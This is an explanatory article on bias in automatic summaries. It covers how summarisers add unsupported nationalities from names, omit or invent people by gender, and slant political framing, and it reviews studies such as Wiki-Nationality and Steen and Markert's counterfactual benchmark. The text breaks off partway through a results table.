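# Bias in Automatic Summaries: Nationality, Gender and Political Slant

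## What counts as bias in a summary

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to turn one or more documents, called the source text, into a shorter text. Search engines, web browsers, phones and office software now summarise news stories, messages and meetings. A summary is biased when it departs from the source text in a way that depends on who the text is about, or that favours one political side. Source texts have biases of their own, and much of the difficulty in this field is telling those apart from the biases the program adds.

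Here is an invented source text:

> On Tuesday Eastbrook council voted 14 to 11 to close two of its five day centres for older people, which will save £400,000 a year. Conservative councillors called the decision responsible budgeting, while Labour councillors called it an attack on the vulnerable. Linh Pham, a local teacher, chaired a public meeting before the vote. George Hill, 81, who has heart failure, and Margaret Dunn, 83, who has Parkinson's disease, both spoke there.

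Suppose that a program produces these three summaries of it:

- Vietnamese teacher Linh Pham chaired a public meeting before Eastbrook council voted to close two day centres.
- George Hill, who has heart failure, and Margaret Dunn spoke before Eastbrook council voted to close two day centres.
- Eastbrook council attacked the vulnerable on Tuesday when it voted to close two day centres for older people.

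The word "Vietnamese" has no basis in the source text. Pham may be Vietnamese, or may come from a family that has lived in Eastbrook for three generations. The program most likely inferred it from the name. Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, call this associative bias, a model's tendency to link a name or group with a role, trait or nationality that the source text does not support. They also include gender stereotypes, such as linking women with the word "nurse".

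The summaries of George Hill and Margaret Dunn are both accurate, but his includes his illness and hers omits it. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, use the term "inclusion bias" when a person's apparent group affects the chance that a summary mentions that person, and the term can easily be extended to facts about the person. We can't tell from one example whether the Dunn summary is biased in this way. Her diagnosis came last in the source text, and the program may have run out of room. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a test of 30 language models, adopts a definition of social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice". Because the asymmetry must be systematic, a lopsided summary is evidence of bias only if the same thing keeps happening to the same group.

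The summary about an attack on the vulnerable repeats Labour's description of the vote as fact and omits the £400,000. This is framing bias, a tilt in what a summary selects, stresses or words strongly. It is political slant when the tilt is towards the left or right, or for or against a party.

### How an unsupported word gets in

An extractive summary copies wording from the source text, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. A purely extractive program could not have written "Vietnamese", because the word was not in the source text. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) proposes telling language models to summarise extractively, in the hope that wording closer to the source will be more neutral. This would help less with the other two faults, because an extractive program can still leave out Dunn's diagnosis, or slant a summary by copying the Labour sentence and skipping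 the Conservative one.

An abstractive model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At step $t$ it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary,

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the source text and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are the words of the summary so far. The model learned how to compute these probabilities in two stages. Pre-training is its first training, on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning is later training for a task, in this case on pairs of articles and summaries. General chat models summarise on request, often without fine-tuning on such pairs, but they too write word by word.

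Each word in a summary can come from the source text, from associations the model learned in training, or from both. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, separate these by removing the source text and checking whether the model still predicts the same word. In one of their examples, a summary of an article about the London mayoral election, the model can continue "Sadiq" with "Khan" without the article, but it needs the article to continue "David" with "Cameron". They run this check on both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model. If only the fine-tuned model predicts the word without the article, the association probably comes from the fine-tuning data, and if only the pre-trained model does, it probably comes from pre-training. Xu and Durrett acknowledge that the method can show that learned associations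 are enough to produce a word, but not that the full model relied on them.

The association with "Khan" happens to be right. Much the same process can put "Vietnamese" in a summary. Names like Pham often appear near the word "Vietnamese" in training text, so a source text containing the name makes that word more likely in the summary. Researchers call this correlation spurious because it exists in the training text but is no evidence about a particular teacher in Eastbrook.

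The result is a hallucination, meaning summary content that the source text does not support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish hallucinations that garble material from the source text (such as a summary in which Pham is a councillor) from those that add something from outside it, as "Vietnamese" does. They also point out that a hallucination can be true. If Pham does hold a Vietnamese passport, the summary is accurate by luck. Maynez and colleagues would accept true additions that improve a summary, though they note that researchers disagree on this. Accepting them is awkward where bias is concerned, because a guess from a name will be right about many people but wrong mostly about those whose names do not fit the stereotype of their nationality.

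Training does little to discourage such guesses. Maynez and colleagues explain that most systems learn to raise the probability of a reference summary word by word, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness to the source text. The reference summaries may also contain outside facts. In XSum, a widely used collection of 226,711 BBC articles, the reference is the journalist's introductory sentence, which often includes true details that the rest of the article lacks. Fine-tuning on thousands of these pairs trains a model to add details that are not in the text it summarizes.

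ROUGE, the usual quality score, does not catch the problem either. It measures the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. If the reference is "Teacher Linh Pham chaired a public meeting before Eastbrook council voted to close two day centres", a summary that adds "Vietnamese" to the front still shares all 16 of its words. The common version of ROUGE-1 divides twice the shared words by the total words in both texts, so this summary scores 32/33, or 97. A faithful paraphrase, "After residents met under a local teacher, councillors decided that two centres for older people will shut", shares four words with the reference and scores 24. ROUGE gives a rough idea of whether a summary covers the right material, and researchers on bias mostly use it to check that a remedy has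 not ruined the summaries.

### Framing and slant

A summary can be slanted without containing a hallucination, so political slant requires a different definition. The usual starting point is *Framing*, an essay by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). Entman argues that a writer frames a subject by selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient than the rest, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or what should happen next. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Writers can make a fact salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a symbol the audience already knows.

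Both parts of the definition apply to the Eastbrook example. The summary selects the closures and omits the saving. It makes Labour's moral judgement salient by putting it in the main clause, without the words "Labour councillors called it". A Conservative version that leaves out the older people would be just as easy to write: "Eastbrook council budgeted responsibly on Tuesday, saving £400,000 a year." Entman argues that omissions can matter as much as inclusions, because readers who never see the other interpretation have little to weigh against the one they get. He uses an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease threatens 600 people and the same programme can be accurately described as one that saves 200 of them or one under which 400 die.

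Two of his cautions apply to measuring slant in summaries. Analysts who add up the positive and negative statements in a text treat them all as equally prominent, so they can miss the frame that most readers pick up. A frame in the text also may not affect readers, who may already hold firm views.

Bias also depends on what counts as neutral. *What Drives Media Slant?*, a study of American newspapers, built an index from phrases that one party in Congress uses much more than the other. The index can compare newspapers with one another, but it has no benchmark for unbiased reporting. Summaries are easier to judge because each can be compared with its source. The Eastbrook report gives each party one phrase, so a summary that keeps only one of them no longer has the report's balance. But if the report had come from a Labour newsletter, a faithful summary would also lean towards Labour, and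 it is unclear whether that should count against the program.

### Two standards of fairness

The same uncertainty affects summaries of texts about men and women. If a long news report names 70 men and 30 women, and a summary has room for ten names, it is unclear how many of the ten should be women.

One standard is equal representation. HELM counts male and female words across the texts that a model generates and measures how far their shares lie from an even split. The score is half the sum of the two gaps. Five male words and two female words, for instance, give

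$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\left|\tfrac{5}{7}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|+\left|\tfrac{2}{7}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|\right)=0.214.$$

The other standard is that a summary should not amplify whatever imbalance the source text contains. Steen and Markert keep HELM's arithmetic for word counts but replace the even split with the shares in the source text. If each name counts as one word, the two scores for the 70/30 report come out like this:

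| Names in the summary | Distance from an even split | Distance from the source text | Share of the men kept | Share of the women kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 men, 5 women | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.1% | 16.7% |
| 6 men, 4 women | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.6% | 13.3% |
| 7 men, 3 women | 0.2 | 0.0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 9 men, 1 woman | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12.9% | 3.3% |

No summary of this report can score zero on both measures of bias, because the report names 2.3 times as many men as women. The program would have to keep a woman's name 2.3 times as often as a man's to reach an even split. If it gave every name the same chance of being kept, men would outnumber women in the summary by more than two to one. Steen and Markert describe this as the difference between equality of outcome and equality of opportunity.

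In the table, a summary with five men and five women scores 0.2 against the source text under the second standard. A summary with nine men and one woman gets the same score, although only that one amplifies the source's imbalance. The score doesn't show the direction of the difference, so someone who objects only to amplification needs to look at the shares as well.

HELM uses equal representation to detect erasure and over-representation across a model's whole output, though it allows reference points other than an even split. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, give a moral argument for equal representation in summaries of many people's tweets, where the few tweets a program selects get far more attention than the rest. They argue that if two groups write equally well but hold different opinions, each has a claim to be heard, whichever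 is larger. They also present the case for proportional representation and do not choose between the two. They describe a looser test as well, taken from American employment practice, under which no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's. The summary with five men and five women fails this test because the men's rate is 43% of the women's.

Steen and Markert object to equal representation because it obliges a summariser to counteract its source text, which would probably make it less useful. For example, a report of a men's football match may name 22 players and no women, and a program could balance the summary only by inventing women. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) mostly uses the source text's proportions for a similar reason, since a summary is supposed to compress the original and still follow its distribution. As a result, summaries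 reproduce a newspaper's habit of quoting mostly men. Steen and Markert acknowledge this and say their definitions are for people who want the source text reflected faithfully, whatever its biases.

Their standard seems better for a summary of a single document, because it measures what the program did and excludes the journalist's choices. The case for equal representation is stronger when a summary covers a debate among many people.

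When a summary covers many documents, "follow the source text" becomes ambiguous, because documents repeat one another. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) imagine a set of product reviews of which 67% are positive and mostly discuss two topics, while 33% are negative and spread evenly over four. A summary that gives two thirds of its sentences to the positive reviews may have to make the same point twice and drop some of the complaints. They propose that a summary should instead be equally likely to cover the content of each review, positive or negative, so that one sentence can cover dozens of reviews that agree.

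### The counterfactual test

None of these counts can explain why Margaret Dunn's diagnosis disappeared. A counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the source text and compares the summaries, comes closer. The tester would exchange the genders, so that Margaret Hill has heart failure and George Dunn has Parkinson's disease. If the program still drops the Parkinson's, the cause is more likely the disease or its place at the end of the text. If it now keeps the Parkinson's and drops the heart failure, gender is the most likely cause. Many models choose their words partly at random and can summarise the same text differently on two runs, so testers repeat the exchange over many texts and use a scorer (a word list, a classifier or another language model) to turn the summaries into numbers. Steen and Markert exchange first names, pronouns and titles in news reports. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues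 (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, put a new name into a biography and leave the stated nationality unchanged. Because everything else stays fixed, a consistent difference between the summaries must come from the change. However, HELM cautions that an altered text still derives from a text about one group, whereas real texts about different groups can differ in more complicated ways, and the test will miss unfairness that arises from those differences.

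## Names and nationality in biographical summaries

A person's name can change the nationality given in a summary even when the source text states the person's nationality. Ladhak and colleagues showed this with a counterfactual test on thousands of Wikipedia biographies. In one of their examples, the source text describes Jung Lee as a French writer born in Paris, and the summary reads "Jung Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers." This error is worse than "Vietnamese" in the Eastbrook example because the program contradicted its source, whereas in the Eastbrook example it only supplied a detail missing from the source.

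### Swapping the names

Ladhak and colleagues built their test data, Wiki-Nationality, from Wikipedia's list of people by nationality. They collected the biographies of over 9,000 people from 15 countries, kept the opening paragraph of each, and discarded any that did not state a nationality. They then replaced the person's name throughout with the name of someone from another country and changed nothing else. They randomly selected 400 of these altered texts for each pair of countries.

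One of the originals is about Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who was French 100 metres champion five times. The altered version changes his name to Naoki Tsukahara, but he is still from France and the French champion. In the model's summary, Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother, although the source text mentions neither a birthplace nor parents. The French mother suggests that the model drew on both the name and the text, and invented a family that fits both.

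Ladhak and colleagues count an error only when the summary replaces the nationality in the text with the one associated with the new name. This narrow definition excludes summaries that omit nationality or give a third one. For example, if a Cuban name led the model to write "Mexican", that would not count as an error.

The two models tested, BART and PEGASUS, were both fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of BBC articles. In pre-training, BART learned to restore damaged text and PEGASUS learned to write sentences that had been removed from a document. BART gave the wrong nationality in 27.1% of summaries when the new name was Asian, 13.1% when it was European, 3.7% when it was African and 2.8% when it was American (a group that includes Cubans and Brazilians). These averages include cases where the name and the text come from the same country, which count as zero. Excluding them raises the Asian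 figure to about 29%.

PEGASUS made the error in only 4.6% of summaries with Asian names, and in under 2% for every other region. One reason is that it is much more extractive. The fragments it copied from the source text averaged 8.5 words or word pieces, compared with 2 for BART.

The regional averages hide a lot of variation between pairs of countries. Here are some of BART's error rates:

| Nationality in the text | American name | French name | Japanese name | Korean name | Nigerian name |
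|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | – | 5% | 41% | 36% | 4% |
| French | 5% | – | 42% | 43% | 11% |
| Japanese | 13% | 51% | – | 35% | 9% |
| Nigerian | 1% | 21% | 32% | 54% | – |

Summaries almost never described an American with a French name as French, but they made this error for Japanese people half the time. Across all the European names, the error rate was 21% in biographies of Asians and Africans and 6% in biographies of Americans and other Europeans. Asian and African nationalities were therefore also easier to replace, so the problem is not confined to Asian names.

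One possible reason is that the training text contains many Americans with French names but very few Japanese people with them, so the model assigns a low probability to the stated nationality only in the second case. This can't be the full explanation, because there are also many Americans with Japanese names, and the error rate for that combination was 41%.

### Memorised people or associated names

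The models' pre-training text probably included Wikipedia, so BART may have memorised that the real Naoki Tsukahara is Japanese rather than guessed it from his name. Ladhak and colleagues argue against this. All the names came from Wikipedia, they say, so memorisation should have produced high error rates for every nationality. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because a model is more likely to memorise facts about people on Wikipedia who also appear all over the web than about those who hardly appear anywhere else.

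Their better evidence is a control with German, French, Japanese, Chinese and Vietnamese names from a list that did not come from Wikipedia. They inserted these into the same biographies, and the Asian names still caused far more errors. Averaging the cells of their two published grids gives the following rates for BART:

| New name | From Wikipedia | From outside Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| German | 12% | 4% |
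| French | 18% | 3% |
| Japanese | 33% | 19% |
| Chinese | 16% | 27% |
| Vietnamese | 33% | 33% |

The Vietnamese results are the same in every cell of both grids. Two separate samples of names would hardly produce that, so it is safer to ignore the Vietnamese row. The other rows support the paper's main point, since the gap between European and Asian names did not close and if anything grew wider. Memorisation of individuals can't explain that gap. But the German, French and Japanese rates fell considerably, which suggests that memorisation did add to the errors for those names, although the outside list may also have contained names less typical of each country. The rise for Chinese names is hard to explain either way.

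A model can also use its memory of one person to guess another's nationality. In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, Inoshita (2026) prompted a language model to recall famous people with the same name as a given person or a similar one, then took a vote among their nationalities. This method picked the correct nationality out of 99 in 81.7% of cases, more often than asking the model directly. Someone who has never appeared on Wikipedia may share a surname with several people who have. The experiment doesn't show that summarisers work this way, but it suggests that remembering people and associating names are harder to separate than the control assumes.

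### Tracing the errors to pre-training

Ladhak and colleagues tested whether the associations were present before fine-tuning. They gave the pre-trained models sentences of the form "Naoki Tsukahara is a citizen of ___" and scored each country as the missing word. They counted a model as correct if the country associated with the name scored highest. Other wordings, such as "is from", gave similar results.

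BART was right for 92% of Vietnamese names, 89% of Japanese, 82% of Korean and 76% of Chinese. Its accuracy averaged 55% for European names, 35% for African and 14% for American. PEGASUS did worse overall but better on Chinese names, at 87%.

The researchers call this accuracy "intrinsic bias", meaning bias inside the model rather than in how it performs a task. The term can be confusing, because a high score means that the model knows which country a name usually comes from. That knowledge would be useful in a quiz, but it does harm when it leads the model to contradict the text.

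They then ranked the countries twice, by the model's accuracy on the probe and by the error rate in the summaries, and computed Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between country $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of countries. Two identical rankings give 1 and two unrelated ones give about 0. The result was about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS. For versions of BART fine-tuned on two other news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and the New York Times, it was 0.91 and 0.94. With 15 countries, a correlation of 0.8 means that a country's two ranks typically differ by nearly three places, and 0.94 means that they differ by one or two.

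Probe accuracy and error rate match closely for two such different measurements. The match is weaker within Asia, where Korean names caused the most errors in BART's summaries although the model placed Vietnamese and Japanese names more accurately. The sample is also small, at 15 countries, and a third factor, such as how distinctive a country's names are, could raise both measurements. To show that the association between names and nationalities causes the errors, researchers would have to weaken it in the pre-trained model and see whether the errors fall.

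### What lowered the error rate

XSum is noisy, and error rates dropped to single figures when Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned BART on CNN/Daily Mail or the New York Times instead. The reference summaries in those two collections are also more extractive, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from cleaner data and how much from teaching the model to copy.

They also tried changing less of the model. In ordinary fine-tuning, all of a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) can change. Adapters are small sets of new parameters that a developer inserts into the model and trains while the original ones stay fixed. A cruder option trains only the last layer of the part of the model that writes the summary. The table compares the three methods on XSum. ROUGE-L is a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that two summaries share in the same order.

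| Training method for BART | Asian | European | African | American | All names | ROUGE-L | Average length copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 27.1% | 13.1% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 12.9% | 36.4 | 2.1 |
| Adapters | 12.8% | 8.1% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 35.1 | 1.7 |
| Last layer only | 11.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 4.6% | 32.6 | 4.7 |

Adapters are the more interesting result because they roughly halved the overall rate without making the model copy more, though they lowered ROUGE by about one point. Training only the last layer cut the rate further, but the summaries were worse and more extractive.

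Ladhak and colleagues conclude that these choices reduce the number of errors without changing their distribution across countries. This holds for the broad order, with Asian names first, European names second and the others far behind, but the proportions changed. The Asian rate was 2.1 times the European rate with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.6 times with adapters and 3.8 times when only the last layer was fine-tuned.

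Adapters reduce an error that comes from pre-training, even though they change the pre-trained model less than full fine-tuning does. A plausible explanation is that the error also depends on fine-tuning. BART learned in pre-training that Tsukahara is a Japanese name. From fine-tuning on XSum, it learned to open a summary with background facts, whether or not the article contains them. With adapters, the model still associates the name with Japan but is probably less inclined to add such facts. If so, pre-training largely determines which nationality the model adds, and fine-tuning determines how often it adds one.

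### Why Asian names?

Ladhak and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the Asian figures and leave it to later work to decide between them. Pre-training text may describe Asian people in stereotyped ways, so that a model comes to treat being Asian as an essential part of a person and their name. The cause may instead be how closely a language is tied to one country. Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese are each strongly associated with a single country, whereas Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania, so a Swahili name doesn't point to either in particular. Finally, the spelling of some names may be easier to recognise.

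The results for Cuban and Tanzanian names fit the explanation from language, since both have an error rate of almost zero in BART's summaries and both are common in other countries. But the narrow definition of an error may account for some of this. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to choose from 99 nationalities for each name in a large set. With no examples to learn from, the model was right 76% of the time, and its most frequent mistakes included calling Cubans Mexican, Jamaicans American and Uruguayans Argentine. If BART made similar mistakes, it may have given many people with Cuban names a false nationality that the narrow definition didn't count as an error.

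Larger models also struggle with names shared across countries. In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) tested GPT-5 on the names of academics from 99 countries, and it picked the right country 58.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 75.3% when they merged the countries into 39 groups, and to 79.1% with 12 groups. Many of its mistakes were therefore between neighbouring or culturally related countries. A name like Andrey Ivanov, for instance, is found in both Russia and Ukraine.

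GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.1-mini, but the two tests are not comparable. Inoshita used names taken from Wikipedia, and some of those people may have appeared in the model's training data. Ming and colleagues assigned each academic the nationality of their institution's country, so a Chinese physicist who has only published from Paris counts as French.

They also used another model, GPT-4o, to check whether the names in their data were plausible for the countries. It accepted about 95% of the names for East Asian countries and about 60% for African ones. This is some evidence that East Asian names are easier to match to a country, which is consistent with the explanations based on language and spelling. But GPT-4o may also be less accurate on African names, and the workplace labels may be less reliable for African countries.

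Stereotyped descriptions could still play a part. Testing this would require comparing names that are equally easy to link to a nationality but belong to groups that the training text describes differently, and none of these results includes that comparison.

### Does bias inside a model carry over to its tasks?

Before Ladhak and colleagues, several researchers had looked for a link between bias inside a model and bias in its output, and had found little. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, studied word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. Words used in similar ways get similar lists. They measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test, which starts from how much closer a word $w$ is to one set of words $A$ (career words, say) than to another set $B$ (family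 words):

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b).$$

Here $\cos$ measures how similar two lists of numbers are. The test adds up these similarities for a set of male words, subtracts the total for a set of female words, and scales the result.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deliberately made embeddings more or less biased, either by altering the training text or by adjusting the finished embeddings. They used each set in systems for detecting hate speech or for coreference, which means working out whom a word like "she" refers to. They then compared each system's accuracy for different groups. Across hundreds of models, the bias in the embeddings and the bias in the tasks showed a moderately high correlation in a handful of conditions. In most conditions there was no correlation, or even a negative one.

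Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, worked with pre-trained language models, which are closer to BART. Reducing bias in the models before fine-tuning them for two classification tasks did little to reduce discrimination afterwards. Biases in the fine-tuning data better explained the differences between groups. Pre-training still mattered somewhat, since simple changes to the fine-tuning data did not work on pre-trained models.

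Evidence on the other side comes from *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020), which explored reducing bias in a model once, before fine-tuning, so that later tasks would benefit. Ladhak and colleagues cite it as showing that a model's biases do affect fairness in its tasks.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers compare. Ladhak and colleagues used both their probe and their summaries to test whether a model connects a name with a country, with names from the same collection. The measures are much less closely related when researchers test whether male words lie closer to career words than female words do, then compare the result with errors in detecting hate speech.

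Two later studies support this reading. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with word lists drawn from the tasks. The correlation becomes moderate to high for coreference but remains weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisits earlier work that found a strong correlation when it measured both kinds of bias on one dataset. Measuring the bias inside the model on a different dataset made the correlation disappear ($r^2 = 0.025$).

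The tasks also differ. A summariser that writes "Japan" after a Japanese name is doing nearly the same thing as a model that completes "is a citizen of", whereas a classifier has to turn the text into a label. It learns what the labels mean from the fine-tuning data, so biases in those data have more influence.

The correlation of 0.8 across countries shows that, within one model, the names with the strongest associations cause the most errors. Steed and colleagues asked a different question, whether weakening a model's associations improves its behaviour, and the correlation doesn't answer it. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that fixing the uneven pattern may require changes at the pre-training stage, but they did not try any.

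*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that their associations between Chilean surnames and social class had hardly any effect on their decisions. When the models had to divide 100 points between outcomes such as a more or less prestigious university, most gave upper-class surnames a clear advantage (62 points for Gemini). The models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed. For five of the eight, any effect of the surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent preference for upper-class names. Models with stronger associations were not reliably more biased in their decisions ($r = 0.20$), though eight models are too few to measure that correlation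 well.

These applications contained all the evidence a model needed, but so did the biographies in Wiki-Nationality. The difference may be that fine-tuning on XSum had trained BART to add facts, whereas scoring an application does not require a model to mention the applicant's class.

### Names in other generated text

BART and PEGASUS are several generations old, so their error rates are not reliable estimates for current systems. Gupta and colleagues used Wiki-Nationality again in 2025 to test a training method. But the recent tests of nationality and names in large chat models cover tasks other than summarization, such as naming a country, answering questions and giving advice.

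The most relevant study, *Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025), tests question answering. It takes questions that invite national stereotypes and replaces the nationalities with typical first names. In one, an estate agent is selling two homes, one owned by Santhosh's family and one by Hussein's, and the model has to say which is hard to sell because it smells. The text doesn't indicate which, so the right answer is "unknown". Across six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accuracy on questions like this ranged from 41% for Claude Haiku to 97% for GPT-4o. When the text did contain the answer, accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 99.9%.

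If summaries follow the same pattern, a current model would rarely describe a French athlete as Japanese when the text says he is French. The risk would be greater with texts like the Eastbrook report, which give a name but no nationality. Wiki-Nationality cannot measure that risk because every text in it states the nationality.

Names also affect the advice that chat models give. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) told models "My name is" followed by one of 900 first names from 30 countries, then asked about food, clothing and traditions. Another language model judged whether each answer favoured the culture of the name's country. The researchers then calculated how much more often the models favoured that culture when given the name than when given no name. Japanese and Korean names had some of the strongest effects, much as in BART's summaries. For some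 countries, including Switzerland, Canada and Sweden, names had no such effect in several models. When several countries share a name, the models tended to favour the country with the most text about it. For example, "Carlos" led to Mexican suggestions about three times as often as Spanish ones.

Presuming a user's background from their name may occasionally be welcome in chat, since some users called Jun do want Japanese recipes, but the reader of a summary wants to know what the source text said. Models can also infer someone's background from cues other than names. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, by Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, compared six ways of signalling a user's identity, including names and explicit statements, across seven models. The results were highly correlated overall but varied enough to change some conclusions about bias. A model that handles Linh Pham's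 name well might still go wrong if the report mentioned her birthplace or first language instead.

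## Men and women in news summaries

A summary that gives someone the wrong nationality is easy to check, because the source text states the right one. It is harder to tell whether summaries favour men over women, because the news itself mentions men more. Steen and Markert counted words such as "he", "mother" and "sons" in two standard collections. Male words made up 62% of the total in the CNN/Daily Mail articles and 74% in XSum's BBC articles. (A table in the same paper implies 66% for CNN/Daily Mail.)

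The articles also differ in subject. Steen and Markert split them into those with more male words and those with more female words, then looked for other words that were much more common in one group. These included "league", "season" and "club" in the male articles, and "husband" and "children" in the female ones. In XSum, brackets were also a sign of a male article, because sports reports put results in them.

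### A sexist program with a good score

To show how this skew can mislead a bias test, Steen and Markert wrote four simple programs that copy sentences from an article. They classified each article as sport, family or neither by counting keywords, and scored the summaries by their shares of male and female words. The table shows how far these shares are from an even split, which is HELM's standard, and from the shares in the source text, which is Steen and Markert's standard.

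| Program | Sentences it copies | CNN/Daily Mail: even split | CNN/Daily Mail: source text | XSum: even split | XSum: source text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any three | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Lead | The first three | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Topic | Six from sport, one from family, three from other articles | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Sexist | The three with the most male words in sport and the most female words in family articles; any three from the rest | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

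The sexist program looks like the fairest of the four when its summaries are compared with an even split between male and female words. Only 14% of the gendered words in sports articles were female, so it had few female words to remove there. The figure was 49% in CNN/Daily Mail's family articles, so it could add many more. If it cut the female share from 14% to 5% in sport and raised it from 49% to 90% in family articles, and both topics supplied the same number of gendered words, the overall share would be 47.5%, almost an even split. HELM used the same two collections and the same standard, so its scores for real summarisers partly reflect the gender balance of the articles.

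Comparing summaries with the source text correctly shows no bias in the random and lead programs, but the topic program still scores worse than the sexist one. Steen and Markert regard this as a false alarm, because the topic program ignores gender and just copies more from sports articles, where most of the people are men. Some editors would disagree, since a news app that gave sport six times as much space as family matters would make women less visible whatever the reason. But the score can't show whether a program treats men and women differently when the articles about them have different subjects.

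### Rewriting real articles

The remedy is a counterfactual test in which gender is no longer correlated with an article's topic. Steen and Markert created the articles for this test by rewriting real ones, after rejecting two easier methods. Picking a balanced subset of existing articles would require them to know every relevant bias in advance, and a language model asked to write new ones would add biases of its own.

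The benchmark is built from OntoNotes, a collection of texts with labels showing which names and pronouns refer to the same person. Software can predict these links, but it may make different mistakes for men and women. The benchmark uses 683 articles from the Wall Street Journal and the Chinese news agency Xinhua, each mentioning at least one person by a first name, title or gendered pronoun. A program made 20 versions of each article, 13,660 in all, by changing first names, pronouns and titles. The new first names were popular ones from the 1990 US census, and surnames stayed the same.

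Steen and Markert made two sets of article versions. In the mixed set, half the people in each version are men and half are women, so men and women compete for a place in the summary. These versions come in pairs that use the same names with the genders reversed. In the single-gender set, half the versions of each article include only men and the other half only women.

The rewriting did not seem to spoil the articles. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well a summary selected important content, GPT-3.5 gave similar ratings to summaries of the original and rewritten texts. The largest drop was from 3.85 to 3.50, for the smallest Llama-2 chat model.

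### Three measures

The benchmark's main measure of inclusion bias compares how often summaries mention the men and women in the source text. Let $p_1$ be the share of people mentioned from the gender that does better, and $p_2$ the share from the other. The score is the ratio of their odds, minus 1:

$$\text{inclusion bias}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}-1.$$

If summaries mention 25% of the women and 20% of the men, the odds are 1/3 and 1/4, and the score is 0.33. Using odds makes it easier to compare a program that names many people with one that names few. A fair program scores 0. The score can't be negative because the larger odds are always divided by the smaller, so chance differences alone will push it slightly above 0.

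Hallucination bias concerns people who appear in the summary but not in the source text. If $m$ is the share of men among those whose gender is identifiable, the score is the distance from an even split:

$$\text{hallucination bias}=\left|m-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The largest version of Llama-2 invented 259 men and 26 women. Men were 91% of the total, for a score of 0.41 out of a possible 0.5. An even split is easier to defend as the baseline here than it was for HELM, because the invented people do not come from a source text.

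Distinguishability is a test for any other difference between summaries of male and female versions. Take one summary $i$ of an all-female version. Let $u_i$ be its average similarity to the summaries of the other all-female versions of that article, and $\bar u_i$ its average similarity to the summaries of the all-male ones. If $u_i$ is larger, the summary counts as distinguishable. With $N$ summaries in total, the score is

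$$\text{distinguishability}=2\times\frac{\text{number of summaries with }u_i>\bar u_i}{N}-1.$$

If 12 of an article's 20 summaries are distinguishable, that article scores 0.2, and random guessing would score about 0. Steen and Markert first replace all names with markers and all pronouns with forms of "they" so that names and grammar don't reveal the gender. They measure similarity both by counting shared words and by using a language model to compare meanings. A high score shows that the summaries differ, but not that the difference harms anyone.

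### Who gets mentioned

The experiment covered seven models: BART and PEGASUS, each fine-tuned separately on CNN/Daily Mail and on XSum, and Llama-2 chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Inclusion bias | Invented men | Invented women | Hallucination bias | Distinguishability (shared words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.02 | 238 | 29 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
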